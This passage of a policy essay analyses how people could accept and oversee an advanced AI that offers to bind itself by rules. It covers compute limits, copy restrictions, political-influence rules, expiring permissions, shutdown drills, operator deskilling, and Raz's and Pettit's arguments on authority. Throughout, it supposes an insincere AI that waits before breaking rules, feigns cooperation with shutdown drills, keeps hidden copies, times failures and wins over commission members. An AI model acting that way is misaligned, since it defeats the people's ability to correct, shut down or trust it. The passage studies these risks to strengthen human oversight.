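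The last two rows are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company's expected progress. Including expectations in the test is sensible, because evidence of an acceleration appears only after the research that caused it. But it also gives the company more control over when the rule takes effect. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

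Anthropic eventually ruled that it had met its own threshold, which is some evidence that a party can interpret its rules against itself. But the ruling didn't require a pause, so it burdened Anthropic less than it would have otherwise. The policy's plans for this stage include more security research, fuller records of AI development and external review of risk reports.

The company has also shown restraint that the policy did not clearly demand. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called for regulators with the power to block releases and internal training. Under his proposal, a company would no longer have the final say on whether its safeguards were adequate.

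### Four ways to take the decision away from the AI

The commission could let the AI argue about what a rule means but give it no vote. This follows the maxim most directly and lets an honest AI explain technical facts that people would otherwise get wrong. Decisions would be slower and sometimes worse, since the people voting may understand less than the AI does. They may also accept its arguments without question. The commission can reduce this risk by writing down a provisional view before it hears from the AI and publishing its reasons if it changes its mind. It should also hear the AI in public, because private explanations to the people voting could be undue influence.

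Another remedy is to decide doubtful cases against the proposer. Courts do something similar when they read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. English law on undue influence is even closer to clause (c). If one person trusted another and then agreed to a deal with them that calls for an explanation, a court may presume undue influence unless the trusted party can show otherwise. The commission could likewise require the AI to justify leaving four options out of the electricity briefing.

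Honest proposers and the people they could have helped lose the most from this presumption. Suppose the AI asks permission for 1,000 doubtful acts a year, of which 50 would be violations. Refusing them all prevents 50 violations but also blocks 950 harmless acts. This is worthwhile if preventing an average violation is worth more than 19 times the benefit of an average harmless act. That may well be true of secret contact with a defence minister but not of advice on parking permits, so the commission should not apply the presumption equally to all acts. The commission also needs to decide for itself which cases are doubtful, because otherwise the AI could avoid the presumption by calling every case clear.

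Human panels could decide disputes with help from rival AI advisers, which would have a reason to expose weak arguments. This would suit difficult cases such as the 90,000 letters, where the panel needs to know how the AI found its users and whether it treated critics differently. The panels would be slow and expensive, and the advisers might share the AI's mistakes or its interests. If the AI gave officials 10,000 pieces of advice a day and people disputed 1 per cent of them, there would be 100 cases a day. At two days per case, the commission would need 200 panels, so it would have to leave most cases to simple rules and send the panels a random sample and the most serious complaints.

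The last remedy is to void any rule that people cannot apply without the proposer's help. Before adopting a rule, the commission could test it by having two separate panels apply it to the same 40 invented cases. If the panels agreed on only 24, they would have done little better than coin tosses, which would agree on about 20. The panels might agree that bribery and threats count as "undue influence" but disagree about briefings and letters.

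The drafters should ensure that when a rule is void, the AI loses the permission that the rule was meant to control. If the AI's limits disappeared instead, it would gain by making them incomprehensible. If nobody could apply the rule on briefings, for example, the AI could not brief ministers until the drafters had written a usable one. The drawback is that ministers might have to go without good advice when they needed it most, such as during an epidemic.

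## Setting terms when part of the regime cannot be checked

Meters, rival monitors, interpretability and human judges can each take over part of the checking, but people would still have to take the AI's word for some of the sample proposal. They then have to decide whether to accept that part and what to ask for in return.

### How sure people need to be

Let p be the probability that the proposer is sincere. If people accept its offer and it is sincere, they gain B. If it is insincere, they lose L. On average, accepting is better than refusing if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

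p > L / (L + B).

Suppose an insincere proposer would gain lasting control, and people consider that 20 times as bad as the benefit is good (L = 20B). The threshold is then about 0.95. By the earlier calculation for clean records, an assessor who began at 0.5 would need 29 clean months to reach it if outsiders had a 0.1 chance of discovering a violation each month. If the chance were 0.01, the assessor would need 299 months, or almost 25 years.

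If people could leave the regime early enough to limit the loss to twice the benefit (L = 2B), the threshold would be about 0.67, and seven clean months would be enough at a detection probability of 0.1.

These counts assume that an insincere proposer breaks the rules from the start, so they do not apply to one that waits. If 30 per cent of insincere proposers would wait, the seven months become 12. If half would wait, the assessor's belief cannot rise from 0.5 to above 0.67, however long the record. To get past 0.95, the assessor would have to know that fewer than one insincere proposer in 20 would wait, and nobody has grounds to claim that about an AI more capable than its inspectors.

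People therefore have limited control over p, but they can do a lot to reduce L. If they get L below B, the offer is worth accepting even from a proposer that has no track record and is as likely to be insincere as sincere.

Both quantities measure the difference between accepting the offer and refusing it. An AI that meant harm might do some of it without any agreement, so L counts only the extra harm that acceptance makes possible, for example because people relaxed their controls in return. Accepting a promise that nobody can check adds no harm if people give nothing for it.

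Refusing can also do harm. Suppose people receive ten offers, each 90 per cent likely to be sincere, with L = 20B. They should refuse them all, because accepting all ten would on average gain 9B and lose 20B. But about nine of the ten refusals would be mistakes, and people who needed the better medicines or cheaper power would go without them. Lower stakes would let people accept more of the sincere offers.

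Nobody can put a reliable number on L when the loss might be permanent, because L would include whatever later generations would have chosen for themselves. The formula is more useful for comparing terms than for producing a verdict. It suggests removing the chance of a permanent loss before bargaining over anything else.

### Terms that keep the loss small

The AI should start with a narrow job whose failures people would notice and could undo, such as planning maintenance for the electricity network in one region. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. Each extension needs its own estimate of L and B. A clean record on maintenance is weak evidence of how the AI would behave with control of the whole network, where it might gain from breaking the rules.

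An AI's scope tends to grow even when nobody plans it, and Rost describes three ways this can happen. Legislatures may hand over one area after another, so Rost proposes constitutional limits that are hard to change. In a crisis, the AI might act beyond its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards because it had worked. Rost's remedy is to write crisis rules in advance. Those rules should include an end point for the extra powers, since Rost notes that emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. Boundaries between areas are also blurred. An AI that manages electricity can truthfully point out that power stations depend on gas supplies, and gas supplies on shipping, so Rost proposes that an independent body decide where a mandate ends.

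Permissions should expire unless people renew them. Suppose the commission has 15 members and needs ten votes to end the regime. The AI can then keep it going with six supporters. If the commission instead needs ten votes to renew the regime, the AI has to convince ten members, and unsure members can end it by abstaining. This extends the rule that doubtful cases go against the proposer. But an honest AI can't plan a ten-year project on a one-year permission, so people might allow longer terms for work that they could take over halfway through.

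An expiry date might also encourage an AI to act before the vote if it expected to lose. People therefore need to be able to stop the AI at any time, and doing so must not require abilities they lack. Rost makes this a condition of any acceptable override. The two tests from the dependency table apply here too, so the switch has to work even if the AI is off or lying about the effects of using it.

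Being able to shut the AI down is different from being able to exit, which means that people can manage without it afterwards. If hospitals would lose electricity within an hour of a shutdown, the commission would hardly dare to order one.

The commission can test its exit by switching the AI off on random days and running the services without it. Twelve successful drills would be encouraging, but an exit that fails about 22 per cent of the time would still pass all 12 about one time in 20. Drills also test only whether people can cope without the AI. An AI that intended to resist a real shutdown would have every reason to go along with a drill.

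The threshold can take this uncertainty into account. Let e be the probability that the exit works, and suppose a bad outcome costs 2B if it does and 20B if it does not. The expected loss is then

L = e × 2B + (1 − e) × 20B.

If e is 0.9, L is 3.8B and the threshold is 0.79. If e is 0.5, L is 11B and the threshold is 0.92.

### How reliance becomes entrenchment

Suppose people accept the sample proposal when e is 0.9 and they are 85 per cent sure of the AI's sincerity. The AI runs the electricity network for ten years without a fault. Experienced operators retire, and nobody trains replacements because the job no longer exists. The commission still has its switch, but e has fallen to 0.5 and the threshold has risen to 0.92. People would no longer accept the offer if it were new, yet they can't easily leave. The AI's advantage has become hard to reverse even though nobody broke a rule, and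 a sincere AI could cause this by doing its job well.

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called the underlying problem one of the "ironies of automation": the more reliable an automatic system becomes, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. The recent evidence on AI is more mixed than her account might suggest.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot these growths. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and did not assign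 anyone at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the difference.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they lost it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial's margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so it does not rule out a decline close to the Polish one.

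Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about cause, though over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant while they practised fractions, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. They corrected this in a second experiment, where the figures were 71 and 77 per cent.

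In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so existing differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The session took about 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The experiment shows what people lose when they skip practice, but not what happens to an expert over ten years.

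*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling as contested and notes that studies of earlier technologies mostly point against deskilling. It considers aviation the best-established case. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. Operators would need the skills that decline in order to carry out an exit. After a shutdown, for example, they might remember how to open a circuit breaker but not know which one to open.

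People may also fail to notice the loss. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people who used ChatGPT scored better on logic problems but overestimated how well they had done. The commission should measure operators' unaided skill instead of asking them whether they feel ready.

The evidence does not show how quickly e would fall, or whether it would fall in every job. The commission should still plan for a decline, because keeping people in practice is a far smaller burden than finding out during a shutdown that nobody can run the network.

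### Who pays to keep people in practice

The company that operates the AI has weak reasons to do this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI usually does a job better than its workers but sometimes fails. Giving workers more of the job lowers output now but builds their skills for later. When workers cannot change employers, the firm trains them only as insurance against AI failures, and it concentrates on the least skilled, who have the most to learn. When workers can leave, some of the benefit goes to them or to their next employer. The firm may then train less, or compete for staff by training those already close to the AI's level.

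Neither pattern is designed to produce a crew that could take over a national network. The model also treats failures as accidents with a known probability, but an insincere AI would choose to fail when the human reserve was weak. After ten years without a failure, a company might cut its training budget, but the commission can learn little from that record about how much reserve it needs. The commission should base the size of the reserve on the harm a failure would do and charge the company for it.

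Singh and colleagues list several methods that institutions already use. Some institutions keep certain settings free of AI or require staff to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to AI. Others have staff commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, as the commission's members would in disputed cases.

Better-designed assistance might help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that skill depends on how people use AI as well as whether they have it. It cites earlier work in which assistants that withheld direct answers prevented skill losses, though they did not leave people better off than practising without AI. But in a self-binding regime, the AI would be designing the training of people who might have to replace it, a conflict of interest that practice without the AI avoids.

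### Raz and the case for trusting a record

People accept some authority that they cannot fully check. Most patients, for example, take medicine without being able to explain how it works. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a general justification for this, the service conception of authority, which he revised in *The Problem of Authority*. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. The matter must also not be one where deciding for themselves is more important than deciding well.

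On this view, citizens would not need to understand how an AI runs an electricity network. They might have good reason to follow its instructions if it produced fewer power cuts and lower bills than people could. This is probably the best argument for accepting clauses that nobody can fully check, because insisting on complete understanding would mean refusing help from any system that was much better than people at something.

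But people have to be able to tell that the conditions are met. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, quotes Raz as saying that belief in an authority is "haphazard" without trustworthy grounds. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether Raz's theory presupposes this requirement, although the passage Placani quotes is fairly explicit.

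To judge the AI's record, people need to know what would have happened without it. Rost warns that an advanced AI might change its surroundings so much that nobody could work this out, and that it could shape the measures people use. The commission could reduce this problem by leaving a quarter of the regions to human operators. Those regions would provide a comparison and keep the operators in practice, but would get worse service. The AI could still distort the comparison, for example by buying up spare parts that the human operators needed.

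In Raz's theory, a legitimate directive is supposed to replace people's own weighing of the reasons, much as a court's verdict settles a dispute. This creates another difficulty for using the theory here, because citizens who stop weighing the reasons for long enough may lose the ability to judge whether the authority still deserves to be followed.

Placani also argues that meeting Raz's conditions gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. This is a serious objection to a theory of legitimacy, but it describes the commission's position rather well. The commission can act as if the AI were sincere while doubting that it is, as long as the commission can reverse that decision later. A record of good service supports a renewable permission much better than a permanent one, because it is better evidence of what the AI can do than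 of what it will want to do once nobody can stop it.

### Pettit and the kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when its holder behaves perfectly, because he thinks freedom means not being dominated by anyone. *Digital Domination* (2025) sets out his definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. Pettit's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Republicanism* (2003), recalls the American colonists who objected to a tax of one penny because a government able to take that penny could also take their last. Even if Britain treated them well, they would still be subject to its power.

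By this standard, an AI that people cannot contest or remove dominates them even if p is 1, so more evidence of its sincerity would not help. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds that showing that a decision is justified is not enough, because people also have a claim to know how the powerful reached it and whether they had the authority to make it.

One way to include this in the calculation is to subtract a cost D from the benefit, since people would live under domination even if the proposer were sincere. The threshold becomes

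L / (L + B − D).

If L = 2B and D = B/2, it rises from 0.67 to 0.8. If D is as large as B, people should refuse whatever they believe about the AI. Many republicans, as philosophers call those who hold this view of freedom, would reject trading freedom for cheaper electricity at all. But the formula shows why a working exit matters to both sides of the argument. An exit reduces L, and it also reduces D because an AI that people can dismiss no longer acts with impunity.

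Pettit's argument is stronger against giving an AI new powers than against accepting limits on powers it already has. If the AI already dominates people when it makes its offer, refusing leaves them just as dominated and without the limits. They should then accept whatever restraint they can get, without calling it sufficient or giving up their remaining means of resistance. The traditional republican remedies, such as divided power and regular renewal of office, support much the same terms as the calculation.

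### Terms for the sample proposal

The table applies these terms to the four clauses of the sample proposal.

| Clause | Scope at first | What expires unless renewed | Exit without the AI's help | Skill to keep up | What stays unchecked, and how to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Computing limit | A few metered sites with a low limit | The monthly power allowance | The electricity company cuts the supply | Counting chips and auditing power use | Hidden sites and better algorithms: accept, with a limit low enough to allow for both |
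| (b) No copies outside the list | The same sites, with slow outgoing cables | Each site's annual licence | Staff on the site cut the power and cables | Searching machines and recognising altered copies | Copies made earlier: accept, but assume that a shutdown might miss one |
| (c) No undue political influence | Recorded advice on routine matters, and none on laws about AI | Permission to advise, at each election | Ministries work from their own files with their own staff | Deciding a random share of cases unaided | Slow changes in officials' views: accept only where people can reverse the decisions |
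| (d) No undisclosed plans | No powers in return for this promise | Nothing, since the promise earns no permission | The exits for the other three clauses | Auditing models with tools that people built | Almost everything: take the promise and give nothing for it |

The clauses affect each other's terms. If an unlisted copy survived a shutdown, the exits in the other rows might fail too, so the commission should search for copies before it raises the computing limit or lets the AI advise on anything important. It should use a low value of e until it has searched.

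Clause (c) protects the renewal votes. An AI that had gradually won over ten of the 15 members could have every other permission renewed, and the expiry dates would achieve nothing. The AI should therefore have no part in choosing the members. Renewal votes also need the same safeguards as disputed cases, with public argument and provisional views recorded beforehand. Members should see recent drill results before they vote, because a vote to end the regime is a real choice only if people could carry it out.
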